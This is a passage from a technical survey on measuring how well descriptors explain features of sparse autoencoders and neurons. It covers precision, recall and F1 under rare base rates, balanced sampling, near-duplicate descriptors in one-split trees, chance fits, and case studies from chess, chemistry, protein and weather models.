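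Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 ways of scoring explanations for failures of this kind. They took the correct labels for a neuron's concept and either deleted half of the positive labels at random, which made the concept too narrow, or added random positives until there were twice as many, which made it too broad. A usable score should fall in both cases, and to pass each test it had to fall noticeably for more than 90% of neurons. Accuracy fell for only 24% of neurons when labels were missing and for 70% when there were extra labels. Balanced accuracy fell reliably when labels were missing but for only 54% of neurons when there were extra ones. Precision and recall each failed one of the tests. Five scores passed both: F1, correlation, cosine similarity, the area under the precision-recall curve, and intersection over union, which is TP / (TP + FP + FN).

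Rarity explains most of the failures. Suppose a descriptor matches a feature perfectly, and someone adds false positives until it is true on twice as many inputs. F1 falls from 1 to 0.67, however often the feature fires. Balanced accuracy falls only to 0.990 if the feature fires on 2% of inputs, and to 0.99995 if it fires on one in 10,000.

### How precision depends on the base rate

The base rate here is the share of inputs on which the feature fires. Call it π, and write TPR and FPR for the true-positive and false-positive rates. Out of all inputs, the tree correctly calls a share π × TPR positive and wrongly calls a share (1 − π) × FPR positive. Precision is the correct part of the total:

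*precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)*

For A, true positives make up 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.018 of all examples and false positives make up 0.98 × 0.00714 = 0.007, so precision is 0.018 / 0.025 = 0.72. *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) derives precision from Bayes' theorem and notes that it changes with π, while TPR and FPR do not because each is a share within one class.

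The relationship is simpler as a ratio of correct to wrong positive calls:

*TP / FP = [π / (1 − π)] × [TPR / FPR]*

The last term depends on the descriptor, and the one before it depends on how rare the feature is. TPR / FPR is 126 for A and 12.25 for B. There are 49 silent inputs for each firing one, so A produces 126 / 49 = 2.57 true positives for every false positive, and B produces 12.25 / 49 = 0.25. These ratios give the same precisions as before, 0.72 and 0.20.

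The next table keeps each descriptor's TPR and FPR fixed and changes only how often the feature fires.

| Share of inputs on which the feature fires | Precision of A | Precision of B | F1 of A | F1 of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.33 | 0.05 |
| 2% | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| 10% | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |

A looks excellent for a common feature and poor for a rare one, although it separates firing from silent inputs equally well in every row. Williams (2020) checked the formula on simulated data in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*. Applied to results from 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative cases, the formula came quite close to the actual precision-recall curve for a test set with only 500 positives.

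When a feature is very rare, even a low false-positive rate can make precision low. If a feature fires on one token in 100,000, a descriptor that is true on every firing still needs a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 to reach a precision of 0.5, and few descriptions of ordinary text are that exact.

This also makes it hard to compare precision between features. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes choosing a reference base rate and recalculating precision and F1 as if every dataset had it. With a reference rate of 10%, A's precision would be 0.93 for any feature on which it had the same TPR and FPR. The recalculated score is better for comparing features, but only the original precision gives the share of positive calls that are correct on the actual data.

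### Testing on equal numbers of firing and silent inputs

A researcher may test a rare feature on equal numbers of firing and silent inputs. In the running example, this means keeping all 200 firing inputs and drawing 200 of the 9,800 silent ones at random. A is true on 70 of all 9,800 silent inputs, and only one or two of those are likely to be in the sample. A's precision therefore rises from 0.72 to about 0.99, although the feature and the descriptor are unchanged.

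F1 rises from 0.80 to 0.94 for A and from 0.33 to 0.96 for B, so the ranking changes too, and B now looks like the better description. Sampling has discarded 98% of the silent inputs, which cuts B's false positives from 800 to about 16. A's main weakness is the 20 firings it misses, and all 20 remain in the sample. For these two descriptors, B scores higher than A once firing inputs make up more than about 40% of the sample.

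Balancing the training data can do more damage, because it can change which descriptor the tree selects. On the natural data, the weighted Gini impurity is 0.014 for A and 0.032 for B, so the tree splits on A. On balanced data, it is 0.098 for A and 0.075 for B, so the tree splits on B instead. Williams argues that the class ratio in the training data should not affect the test curves of a classifier that outputs probabilities, since it only shifts the threshold. That argument does not apply to a one-split tree, because the tree can use only one descriptor.

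Some published scores use a more extreme design called top-and-random sampling, in which half of the test inputs are those that activate the neuron most strongly. Oikarinen and colleagues tried it with 25 inputs from the top 0.2% and 25 random ones. Correlation had been the best score in their study, but with this sampling it failed the test with extra labels, decreasing for only 60% of neurons instead of 99.9%. On neurons whose meaning was known, its success at ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones dropped from 0.88 to 0.66.

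Balanced samples are still useful. A feature that fires on one token in 100,000 will fire about ten times in a million random tokens, so estimating recall requires searching for inputs where it fires. When people supply the labels, labeling 400 inputs also takes much less work than labeling 10,000. Recall, the false-positive rate and balanced accuracy are the same on average in balanced and random samples.

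Precision measured on a balanced sample has to be converted to the natural firing rate. The conversion multiplies the balanced sample's ratio of correct to wrong positive calls by the natural ratio of firing to silent inputs. For A, this gives 126 × 1/49 = 2.57, so the converted precision is 2.57 / (2.57 + 1) = 0.72. F1 combines the converted precision with the recall.

But the conversion magnifies chance errors. Nearly one balanced sample in four would contain no false positives for A, giving a converted precision of 1.00, while a sample with three would give 0.55. A better method is to keep every firing input and draw as many silent ones as the budget allows. A sample with 5,000 silent inputs would contain about 36 false positives, enough for a reasonable estimate.

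The silent inputs must also be drawn at random. If a researcher picks near misses, such as chess positions one move before the feature fires, the false-positive rate describes only those near misses, and the formula cannot recover the natural precision.

### How precision came to stand for interpretability

Papers differ in the direction of prediction, so naming the two quantities behind "precision" and "recall" is safer than using those terms. P(descriptor given firing) is the share of a feature's firings on which the descriptor is true, and P(firing given descriptor) is the share of the descriptor's cases on which the feature fires. They are 0.90 and 0.72 for A, and 1.00 and 0.20 for B.

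When researchers call a feature interpretable, they often mean that P(descriptor given firing) is high. This emphasis fits the problem sparse autoencoders are meant to solve. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. If each accounted for a quarter of the firings, each of the four descriptors would score 0.25. A feature that fired only on Korean text would score 1.00, even if it missed most Korean text.

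In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) set out to show specificity, meaning that the concept is reliably present when a feature is active. They had another model use a rubric to rate about 1,000 activations for each of four features from a large language model. For the feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge, while weaker ones included references to other bridges and tourist attractions.

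Effort probably matters as well. Anyone can record a feature's activations, pick out 20 passages on which it fires and read them. Estimating P(firing given descriptor) requires finding passages where the concept is present, including those on which the feature does not fire, and for ordinary text somebody has to label them.

*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026), a study of a protein-structure model, suggests how closely an interpretability test can follow this one quantity. Jedryszek and Crook gave a language model four stretches of protein on which a feature fired and one on which it did not. They counted the feature as interpretable if the language model picked the odd one out at least half the time, and 17 of 141 features passed. They then selected features that fired on the same amino acid, a building block of proteins, at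 least half the time. This gave 25 features, including 14 of the 17. A rule that used only the mix of amino acids also found the odd one out slightly more accurately than the language model (0.363 compared with 0.343).

Ten of the 17 features that passed fired on at most 18% of the occurrences of their preferred amino acid. A low rate isn't necessarily a fault in the feature. One of the ten fired on the amino acid histidine, mainly where it begins a particular three-letter motif, and it detected nine of the 23 copies of that motif in the data. The label "histidine" fits its firings well but is far too broad. The odd-one-out test can't reveal this because it doesn't check the histidines on which the feature doesn't fire.

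### The chess and Othello scores

Karvonen and colleagues used precision and F1 to build two measures of a whole sparse autoencoder. They studied two networks trained only on lists of moves, one from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random Othello games. For each network, they trained more than 500 autoencoders on the activations after the sixth of eight layers.

Their coverage score averages the best F1 for each descriptor:

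*coverage = (1/|G|) × Σ over g in G of max F1(i, t; g)*

Here G is the list of descriptors, and the maximum runs over features i and cut-offs t. For the other measure, board reconstruction, Karvonen and colleagues listed all the features for each descriptor whose P(descriptor given firing) was at least 0.95 on the training games. On the test games, they predicted that a descriptor was true whenever any feature on its list fired, computed the F1 for each board, and averaged the results.

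These were the best scores in 2024:

| | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder on an untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Reconstruction is much higher than coverage because many features fire on combinations. A feature that fires when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 is precise for both facts, but it misses most positions where only one of them holds, so its F1 for either is low. Reconstruction pools many such features, which together can cover most of the cases. High reconstruction with much lower coverage therefore suggests that the features jointly carried most of the board, but that a typical piece on a typical square did not have a feature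 of its own.

Later work adopted coverage as a measure of interpretability. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* reports a coverage of 0.53 for the neurons of a wide chess network, compared with 0.45 for a sparse autoencoder on a narrower one, and concludes that the wide network is more interpretable.

Such averages need some care, because even F1 depends on the base rate. A rule that always predicts "yes" has a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the base rate π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). This is 0.04 for a descriptor that is true on 2% of inputs, 0.52 at 35%, and 0.95 at 90%.

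The results for individual chess descriptors show why an untrained network is a useful comparison. For "the player to move could give check", the best feature had an F1 of 0.54 on the trained network and 0.52 on the untrained one. For "the player to move has a queen", the scores were 0.96 and 0.93. For "the player to move is in check", they were 1.00 and 0.13. Only this last pair is strong evidence of something the network learned. Karvonen and colleagues attribute high scores on the untrained network to descriptors that correlate with the move number or with patterns in the notation. For common descriptors, part of the reason would also be that always answering "yes" already scores well.

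Pieces on their starting squares had an even larger effect on the score. Linear probes find very little information about the board after the chess network's first layer, yet an autoencoder trained there reached a reconstruction score of 0.52 when the score included these pieces. Without them, it scored 0.01. Early in a game most pieces haven't moved, so a feature that tracks only the position in the text can predict much of the board. Karvonen and colleagues therefore excluded these squares from their chess results, which lowered the linear probe's score only from 0.99 to 0.98. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) found no equivalent control in the language-model benchmarks they discuss.

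### Broad descriptions and unreliable features

A low P(firing given descriptor) can mean that the description is too broad or that the feature misses cases it ought to catch.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) discuss the problem of overly broad descriptions in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Their example is a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "fires on 'stop'" is true of every firing but wrongly predicts firing on every other use of the word, yet an earlier automated method gave it a high score. Because they use the explanation to predict firing, they describe it as having good recall and poor precision. They argue that the problem gets worse as autoencoders grow and their features become sparser and more specific, which agrees with the base-rate formula.

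"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" tested explanations made of word patterns because having GPT-4 check the precision of English explanations was too expensive. The method takes up to 16 passages that activate a feature, cuts each to the shortest ending that still activates it, and checks which of the remaining words can be blanked out. The resulting patterns are then used to predict where the feature fires in other text. The results varied widely. The patterns for one feature had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, and those for another had 0.06 and 0.05.

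A narrower description doesn't help if the feature fires on some passages and not on others just like them. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using a description. They gave a language model 15 passages on which a feature fired, asked it to write ten similar ones, and measured the share of new passages that activated the feature, which they call the feature's sensitivity.

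The test covered 1,347 features from a dictionary of about a million, all with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. A blind check suggests that the fault usually lay with the features rather than the passages. Human raters judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate a feature to be indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

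Those 82 features are only 6% of the total, so most features that looked interpretable were also fairly reliable. But Tian and colleagues left out features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, and those that often stopped activating when the passages were shortened. Together these filters removed 79% of the sampled features, including the rarest. Average sensitivity was also lower in larger dictionaries, at 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. One known cause is absorption, in which a general feature such as "maths" doesn't activate whenever a narrower one such as "algebra" does.

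In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders that keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input. They measured how often a feature that fires on a text also fires on a paraphrase of it. For features that fire on 0.5% to 5% of inputs, a range that includes the feature in the running example, this share fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128. For features that fire on at least half of inputs, it stayed above 0.95 in their main comparison. Rare features often barely make the top k, so a small change in wording can let another feature overtake them. Of the activations closest to the cut-off, 94% disappeared in the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those farthest from it. Some of these losses may be legitimate, because a feature that tracks exact wording should stop firing when the wording changes.

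The two studies disagree on one point. Tian and colleagues found higher sensitivity in autoencoders with more active features per token, but Huang and colleagues found that a larger k made rare features less reliable. This may be because Tian and colleagues took most of their examples from each feature's strongest activations, while Huang and colleagues also counted activations barely above the cut-off.

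The finding on sensitivity and Gao and colleagues' complaint concern the same pattern, in which P(descriptor given firing) is high and P(firing given descriptor) is low. In the sensitivity finding, the feature is used to predict the descriptor, so precision is good and recall is poor. Gao and colleagues use the explanation to predict firing, which swaps precision and recall.

| | P(descriptor given firing) | P(firing given descriptor) |
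|---|---|---|
| Who calls it "precision" | Karvonen and colleagues; Jedryszek and Crook | Oikarinen and colleagues; Gao and colleagues |
| Who calls it "recall" | Oikarinen and colleagues; Gao and colleagues | Karvonen and colleagues; Jedryszek and Crook |
| Related terms | "Specificity" (Templeton and colleagues) | "Sensitivity" (Tian and colleagues; Huang and colleagues) |

One can find out which problem a feature has by inspecting the inputs on which the descriptor is true but the feature does not fire. For A there are 70 of these. If some further property separates them from the 180 on which the feature fires, A is too broad. If they look the same as those 180, the feature is probably unreliable. Their raw activations are also worth checking, because many values just below the cut-off would suggest that it is too high.

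### Which numbers to report

The four counts are the most useful thing to report, since a reader can calculate every score in this section from them. The reader also needs to know what the tree predicts, what cut-off defines firing, and whether the inputs are a random sample. If the sample is balanced instead, the reader needs the natural firing rate to convert the precision back to its value at that rate.

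For readers who want summary scores, it is best to report precision, recall and F1 together. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on artificial data with 16,384 known features, reports all three for autoencoders. It also helps to include the score of a constant answer for comparison. A report on descriptor A might read: "The feature fires on 200 of 10,000 randomly sampled inputs. A is true on 250 inputs, including 180 of the 200. As a predictor of firing, A has a precision of 0.72, a recall of 0.90 and an F1 of 0.80; always predicting 'on' would give an F1 of 0.04." For a feature from a sparse autoencoder, a sensitivity score adds to this information, and Huang and colleagues recommend evaluating this kind of reliability alongside the usual measures.

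Recall depends only on the inputs where the feature fires, so it can be uncertain even when the test set is large. With 200 independent firings, a recall of 0.90 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.85 to 0.93. With 20, the interval is about 0.70 to 0.97, even if the test set also contains a million inputs where the feature doesn't fire. If many of the firings come from the same few games or documents, they aren't independent, and the uncertainty is larger.

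## When several descriptors move together

A one-split tree uses a single descriptor, even if several others would have fitted almost as well, and you can't tell from the fitted rule that they exist. Descriptors of real inputs often overlap. For example, heavy molecules tend to have more polar groups, and a tropical cyclone is also an area of low pressure. The descriptor in the rule may therefore be what the feature tracks, or may only be correlated with it.

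### When the right descriptor is missing

Suppose a feature fires exactly when descriptor C is true, which happens on 500 of 10,000 inputs. Descriptor D is also true on 500 inputs, and both are true on 480.

| | D true | D false |
|---|---|---|
| C true (the feature fires) | 480 | 20 |
| C false (the feature is silent) | 20 | 9,480 |

If both descriptors are on the list, the tree splits on C and makes no errors. If C is not on the list, the tree splits on D. That split has precision and recall of 480/500, or 0.96, and removes 92% of the original Gini impurity.

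Few readers would question the name D with scores like these. D also passes the 0.95 threshold that Karvonen and colleagues set for a "high precision" feature. Testing on held-out data will not reveal the mistake, because D accompanies C there as well and the scores stay near 0.96. A feature that tracked D but occasionally misfired would get the same scores. In the chess study, features that tracked only the position in the text could likewise score well on pieces that had not yet moved.

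### How the name depends on the sample

With C on the list, the choice between C and D depends only on the 40 inputs where they differ. A random half of the data would contain about 20 of these, more than enough for the tree to choose C. But a random sample of 200 inputs has a 45% chance of containing none of them, and then C and D fit equally well and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which name the feature gets.

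The same problem arises in a dataset of 10,000 inputs if the feature fires on only one input in 1,000. The dataset then contains about ten firings, as few as the 200-input dataset, which nobody would plan a study around.

The name changes even more easily when no descriptor on the list matches the feature exactly. Suppose C is missing and the list contains D and a third descriptor, E, which is true on 500 inputs, and C is also true on 478 of them. D makes 40 errors and E makes 44. If these errors fall on different inputs, the tree splits on D in about two thirds of random halves of the data and on E in the rest. Two careful researchers with different samples could therefore publish different wrong names for the same feature, each with a score of about 0.96.

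### How the top split can hide an attribute that matters

A descriptor can also be left out of the rule when it is unrelated to the one the tree splits on. *Hacking a surrogate model approach to XAI* (Wilhelm and Zweig, 2024) shows this for surrogate trees, small trees that an auditor fits to a model's decisions to explain them. The set-up is the same as predicting a feature's firing from descriptors.

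In one example, a bank lends only to elves who earn more than 10 coins a month. The sample has six elves, three of whom earn more than that, and four ogres, two of whom do. The Gini impurity of the bank's decisions is 0.42 before any split, 0.24 after a split on salary, and 0.30 after a split on species. The tree therefore splits on salary, and its one-split rule is "creatures who earn more than 10 coins get credit", with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 1.00. The rule leaves out species, although the bank turns down every ogre.

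Let p be the share of creatures who are elves and q the share with a high salary, and suppose that the two are independent. The impurities after each split are:

*split on species: 2pq(1 − q)*

*split on salary: 2pq(1 − p)*

The split on salary is better whenever p is larger than q, so the tree splits on whichever requirement fewer creatures meet. If 40% of the sample were elves instead of 60%, the tree would split on species, even though the bank's policy would be the same. Wilhelm and Zweig prove that this ordering holds for any number of independent requirements.

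They also consider a milder policy, in which everyone with a high salary gets credit, nobody with a low salary does, and those with a medium salary get it only if they are elves. With equal numbers of elves and ogres, up to half of the sample can have a medium salary before species becomes the top split. At that point, the bank refuses a quarter of all applicants because they are ogres.

The same can happen with a feature that fires only when two conditions both hold, such as a pinned piece and a queen still on the board. The tree splits on the rarer condition, and a reader might conclude that the feature ignores the other one. Here the low precision is a useful warning, but in the example with C and D the score looks excellent.

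### Checking the name against its rivals

Several inexpensive checks show how far to trust the name. They work best in this order.

1. List the ten or so best descriptors with their scores, instead of only the winner. For the feature above, the list would show C with an F1 of 1.00 and D with 0.96. For the bank, it would show species close behind salary. If two descriptors agree on every input, they tie, and the list cannot rank them.

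2. Refit the tree on 100 random halves of the training data and count how often each descriptor wins, keeping each game or document whole. A result such as 67 wins for D and 33 for E shows that the choice is unsettled. The count cannot reveal that C is missing, though. If D is the only good descriptor on the list, it wins every time. For two descriptors that never differ, the count reflects only how the software breaks ties. A program that always takes the first column would give one of them 100 wins.

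3. Look for surrogate splits, which are unrelated to surrogate trees despite the name. CART, the tree-building algorithm that Wilhelm and Zweig also use, finds backup splits that divide the data in nearly the same way as the chosen one, so that it can still classify a case when the main variable is missing. It scores each backup as λ = (m − d) / m, where m is the share of inputs in the smaller branch of the chosen split and d is the share that the two splits send different ways. For D as a backup for C, this is (0.05 − 0.004) / 0.05 = 0.92. If the two never differ, λ is 1, which identifies them as duplicates but does not show which one the feature tracks.

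4. Group near-duplicates, for example those with λ above 0.9, and report the group as the name. "The feature tracks C or D" is a weaker claim than "the feature tracks D", but it is correct. Grouping cannot pick out one member, and for descriptors that never come apart in the data, the group is the most specific name that the data support.

5. Test the feature on the inputs where the rivals disagree. If the dataset has none, build some. This is impossible when the definitions themselves force the descriptors to agree, but then they are two names for one property and there is nothing to settle.

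The surrogate splits in the third step measure how closely a descriptor resembles the winning one, so they miss a descriptor that matters independently. In the sample of ten creatures, species ranks second on the list from the first step but has a λ of zero as a surrogate for salary.

The disagreement test is the most informative of the five because it keeps only the inputs on which the two names differ. For C and D, that leaves 40 inputs, and the feature's pattern of firing on them distinguishes four explanations.

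| What the feature tracks | 20 inputs where only C is true | 20 inputs where only D is true |
|---|---|---|
| C | Fires | Silent |
| D | Silent | Fires |
| C and D together | Silent | Silent |
| Either C or D | Fires | Fires |

D has an accuracy of 0.996 on the full dataset but zero on these 40 inputs. Even 20 inputs of each kind are enough for a clear answer when the feature behaves consistently. If the feature fires on all 20 inputs where only C is true, the 95% confidence interval for its firing rate there runs from about 0.83 to 1.

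When C is missing from the list, the researcher cannot compute it to find these inputs. But they are exactly the inputs that D gets wrong, so reading the 20 false positives next to the 20 missed firings is a good way to discover what the list lacks.

If the researcher has to build the inputs, it is best to start from real ones and change one descriptor while holding the other fixed. The results need some caution, because a network may respond strangely to inputs unlike its training data.

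Saveliev, Kacprzyk and colleagues (2026), in *SeqMaestro*, combined refitting and grouping to search for properties that predict how DNA sequences behave. In one task, their models classified sites by whether a chemical mark returns quickly or slowly after it is removed. The models repeatedly selected versions of one property, the density of the letter pair CG. Some used the number of pairs, others the ratio of the actual to the expected number, and others the number of different six-letter sequences that contain the pair.

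Saveliev and colleagues merged these versions into one descriptor, which passed their test of stability under random subsampling. That descriptor alone separated the two kinds of site with an area under the curve of 0.84, compared with up to 0.87 for models with ten descriptors. Without the merger, different versions could have been selected in different subsamples, and each might have looked unstable. Models that could use only the letter at each position reached 0.64 and produced no stable descriptors.

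They also measure how much accuracy a model loses when they remove a descriptor. This is a sensible test of whether the model depends on that descriptor, but a near-duplicate can hide the loss. In the running example, removing C from the list lowers the F1 only from 1.00 to 0.96, because the tree splits on D instead. C would look almost unnecessary, although it explains every firing.

### Size, polarity and fat-solubility in chemistry

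Chemical language models process molecules written as strings of characters. Researchers have trained sparse autoencoders on several of these models. Size, polarity and fat-solubility are natural descriptors for the resulting features, but they are hard to separate. The usual measure of polarity adds up contributions from a molecule's polar groups, so it tends to grow with size. Lengthening a chain of carbon atoms makes a molecule heavier and more soluble in fat.

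Some studies match features to descriptors by correlation. In *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025) compared 6,144 features with 1,613 computed descriptors and counted a rank correlation of 0.3 or more as a match. On average, each descriptor matched 6.4 features but about 66 of the model's neurons.

A correlation of 0.3 between a feature and a descriptor is too weak to justify naming the feature after that descriptor. Suppose a feature correlates at 0.5 with fat-solubility, and fat-solubility correlates at 0.6 with weight. The feature will then correlate with weight at about 0.3, even if the two are related only through fat-solubility.

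Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*, used a slightly higher threshold. They called a feature "property-associated" if its largest correlation, positive or negative, with any of 36 properties exceeded 0.4. In a model with 32 million parameters, the share of such features rose from 0.10 to 0.21 during training. They call the average of the features' largest correlations "monosemanticity", which normally means having a single meaning. The score doesn't measure that, because a feature that correlates at 0.45 with one property gets the same score as one that correlates at 0.45 with ten. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the score as a measure of alignment with the properties they tested.

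Their method may also favour molecular size. They represent each molecule by a feature's highest activation on any of its tokens, and longer molecules have more tokens. Even a feature that fired on tokens at random would tend to have a higher maximum in larger molecules.

Substructures, such as a nitrate group or a chlorine atom, are easier to test because they are either present or absent. Cohen and colleagues looked for the best feature for each of 14 functional groups. For nitrate, which occurs in about 0.1% of the molecules, the best feature had an F1 of 1.000 and the best neuron only 0.056. The result for alkyl carbon is much less impressive. The best feature scored 0.945 and the best neuron 0.938, but always answering "yes" would also score 0.938 because 88% of the molecules contain alkyl carbon.

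Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?*, came closest to fitting one-split trees. They compared features with about 4,950 patterns of atoms and bonds, tried seven cut-offs for firing, and named each feature after the pattern with the highest F1. That F1 had to reach 0.5 on about 250,000 molecules and again on another 250,000. The second test guards against chance matches, but it does not rule out near-duplicate patterns. About half of the patterns came from making a separate pattern for each atom in a known substructure, so many must overlap, and the best pattern's F1 does not show how close the next one came.

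Kenneth and colleagues' findings also illustrate how much a feature's label depends on the list of descriptors. The model appeared to have one feature for a carbon atom double-bonded to oxygen, which carboxylic acids and amides share, instead of a feature for each group. If the list had contained only the whole groups, the search would probably have named this feature after whichever group was more common in the data. Another feature fired more strongly on carbon atoms that came later in the string. With a list of purely chemical patterns, the search might label it "carbon" and miss its dependence on position. They note that chemistry has no standard set of concepts for such work, whereas proteins and DNA have reference databases.

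In *Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery*, A S, Ranasinghe and Tam (2026) studied a different kind of model, a generative flow network, which builds molecules step by step and learns to spread its output over many high-reward molecules. They found one autoencoder unit that correlated with size at 0.76 and two that correlated with polarity at −0.57 and 0.54.

Two of the eleven target properties A S and colleagues used, size and molecular weight, were effectively the same. They defined size as molecular weight divided by 500, with limits that almost never applied, so any threshold on one has an equivalent on the other, and no sample of ordinary molecules could separate them. They kept both to allow comparison with earlier work but did not count them as independent evidence.

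To find substructures, the researchers compared the 30 molecules that activated a feature most strongly with 30 that did not activate it. A substructure counted if its frequency in the two groups differed by more than 30 percentage points and the difference remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Of 3,959 tests, 280 met this standard. A feature that responds only to molecule size could also meet it, because many substructures are more common in large molecules. The best matches are far more convincing. For separate iodine, chlorine, bromine and fluorine features, the element appeared in 100% of the top molecules and in 0% to 17% of those that did not activate the feature.

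| | Candidates | What counts as a match |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 1,613 descriptors | Rank correlation of at least 0.3 |
| Balaji and colleagues | 36 properties | Largest correlation above 0.4 |
| Kenneth and colleagues | About 4,950 patterns | Highest F1, at least 0.5 on two sets of molecules |
| A S and colleagues | Substructures | Difference of more than 30 points between 30 top and 30 silent molecules |

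None of these rules tests rival descriptors against each other. One way to do that is to choose molecules for which the descriptors predict different firing. Sucrose, for example, is fairly heavy and dissolves easily in water, while naphthalene is much lighter and hardly dissolves in water. Another way is to keep only molecules in a narrow band of weights, such as 300 to 310, and see whether fat-solubility still predicts firing. If its score drops sharply within the band, weight was probably responsible for most of it.

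Even a clear answer would not show that the model learned the property in training. A S and colleagues repeated their linear probes on a network with the same design but random weights. Its scores were within 0.036 of the trained network's on every property. For drug-likeness, which the trained network had learned to maximise, R² was 0.581 without training and 0.586 with it. The network receives each molecule as a graph of atoms and bonds, and every property they probed can be computed from that graph. They conclude that such probes cannot detect what training changed, and that high scores are not evidence of learned chemistry. Whether the untrained network would also yield separate features for the four elements remains untested.

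### Cyclones and low pressure in a weather model

In *Tropical Cyclone Attributes in Sparse Autoencoder Features of an AI Weather Model*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) scored the same features against several physical quantities. They studied GraphCast, a network that predicts the weather six hours ahead from the current and recent state of the atmosphere. Their data covered 205 cyclones at 2,115 points in time.

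The test for position was a one-split rule that predicts a location lies inside a cyclone when a feature's activation is above zero. The test for pressure was the rank correlation, around each storm, between the feature's activation and how far the pressure was below its seasonal normal. In the main autoencoder, the best feature for position had a median F1 of 0.512, compared with 0.203 for the next best. The same feature also had a median correlation of 0.644 with the pressure pattern.

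It is therefore unclear whether this feature tracks cyclones or low pressure. The two scores are on different scales, so comparing them does not show which one it tracks. Position and pressure do not always go together in other features, since two of the four best features for position had negative correlations with the pressure pattern. Liu and colleagues say that the overlap could come from the storms, the way GraphCast encodes them, or the autoencoder, and that their analysis cannot separate these sources.

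The history of Hurricane Dorian in 2019 suggests that the feature does not fire equally on every recorded cyclone. Early on, official records already showed a cyclone, but the feature responded weakly and covered only part of it. The match improved as the storm became organised, reaching an F1 of 0.846 on 1 September, and worsened again near the end. A more direct test would be to check whether the feature also fires on the low-pressure systems that are common outside the tropics. If it does, "low pressure" is the better name.

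The choice of autoencoder also matters. Across five autoencoders trained on the same layer, the best position feature's lead over the runner-up ranged from 0.027 to 0.308. In one, a different feature correlated most strongly with pressure.

Liu and colleagues directly compared two closely related descriptors, a cyclone's current position and its position six hours later. The two areas often overlap because a large storm may move less than its own width in that time. For each of GraphCast's 16 layers, they took the feature that best matched the current position and scored the same activations against the later position. In the first seven layers, the later position typically fitted no better. From the eighth layer onward, it fitted better, even though they had chosen the features for their match with the current position. If they had tested only the current position, they would have given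 these deeper features a plausible label that fitted less well.

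## Good fits that arise by chance

A one-split tree can overfit even though it has only one threshold to adjust. Fitting it means trying every descriptor at every threshold and keeping the best result, and a study of many features repeats that search for each feature. With enough candidates, some will fit well even if none of them is related to the network.

### How many perfect fits to expect

Suppose the data for a feature consist of three firing inputs and three silent ones, the minimum in Zhang's Othello study, and a fair coin toss determines a descriptor's value on each input. The six tosses have 2⁶ = 64 equally likely outcomes. In one, the descriptor is true on exactly the firing inputs, and in another it is true on exactly the silent ones. The tree can label either leaf "on", so both outcomes give a perfect fit, and the probability of a perfect fit is 2/64, or 1/32. A list of 700 independent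 descriptors like this will contain about 700/32, or 22, that fit perfectly, and about 131 more that make a single mistake.

Numerical descriptors are more likely to fit by chance, because the search can also choose the threshold. With six inputs, a random numerical descriptor fits perfectly whenever the three firing inputs have the three highest or three lowest values. That happens in 2 of the 20 possible arrangements, so 700 such descriptors would give about 70 perfect fits.

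Descriptors that are rarely true produce fewer chance fits. If each is true on 10% of inputs, the probability of a perfect fit is 2 × (0.1 × 0.9)³, or about one in 700. Overlap between descriptors doesn't change the expected number of chance fits, but it makes them occur in clusters. Several related descriptors that all fit a feature are therefore weak confirmation of one another.

With n inputs of each kind, a descriptor whose values are set by fair coin flips has a probability of 2/2²ⁿ of separating the two kinds perfectly, which falls quickly as n grows. The table shows the results for 700 such descriptors.

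| Firing and silent inputs | Expected perfect fits | Typical accuracy of the best descriptor | Its accuracy on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 22 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 5 and 5 | 1.4 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 10 and 10 | 0.001 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 50 and 50 | Practically 0 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| 500 and 500 | Practically 0 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

A study of many features needs more data. With 6,900 features and 700 descriptors there are 4.83 million pairs, and about nine of them would still fit perfectly by chance with ten inputs of each kind.

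The running example does not have this problem. Descriptor A is true on 250 of the 10,000 inputs, so if it were unrelated to the feature, it would be true on about 5 of the 200 firing inputs. It is true on 180, which is too many to arise by chance even in a search over a few million pairs of unrelated features and descriptors.

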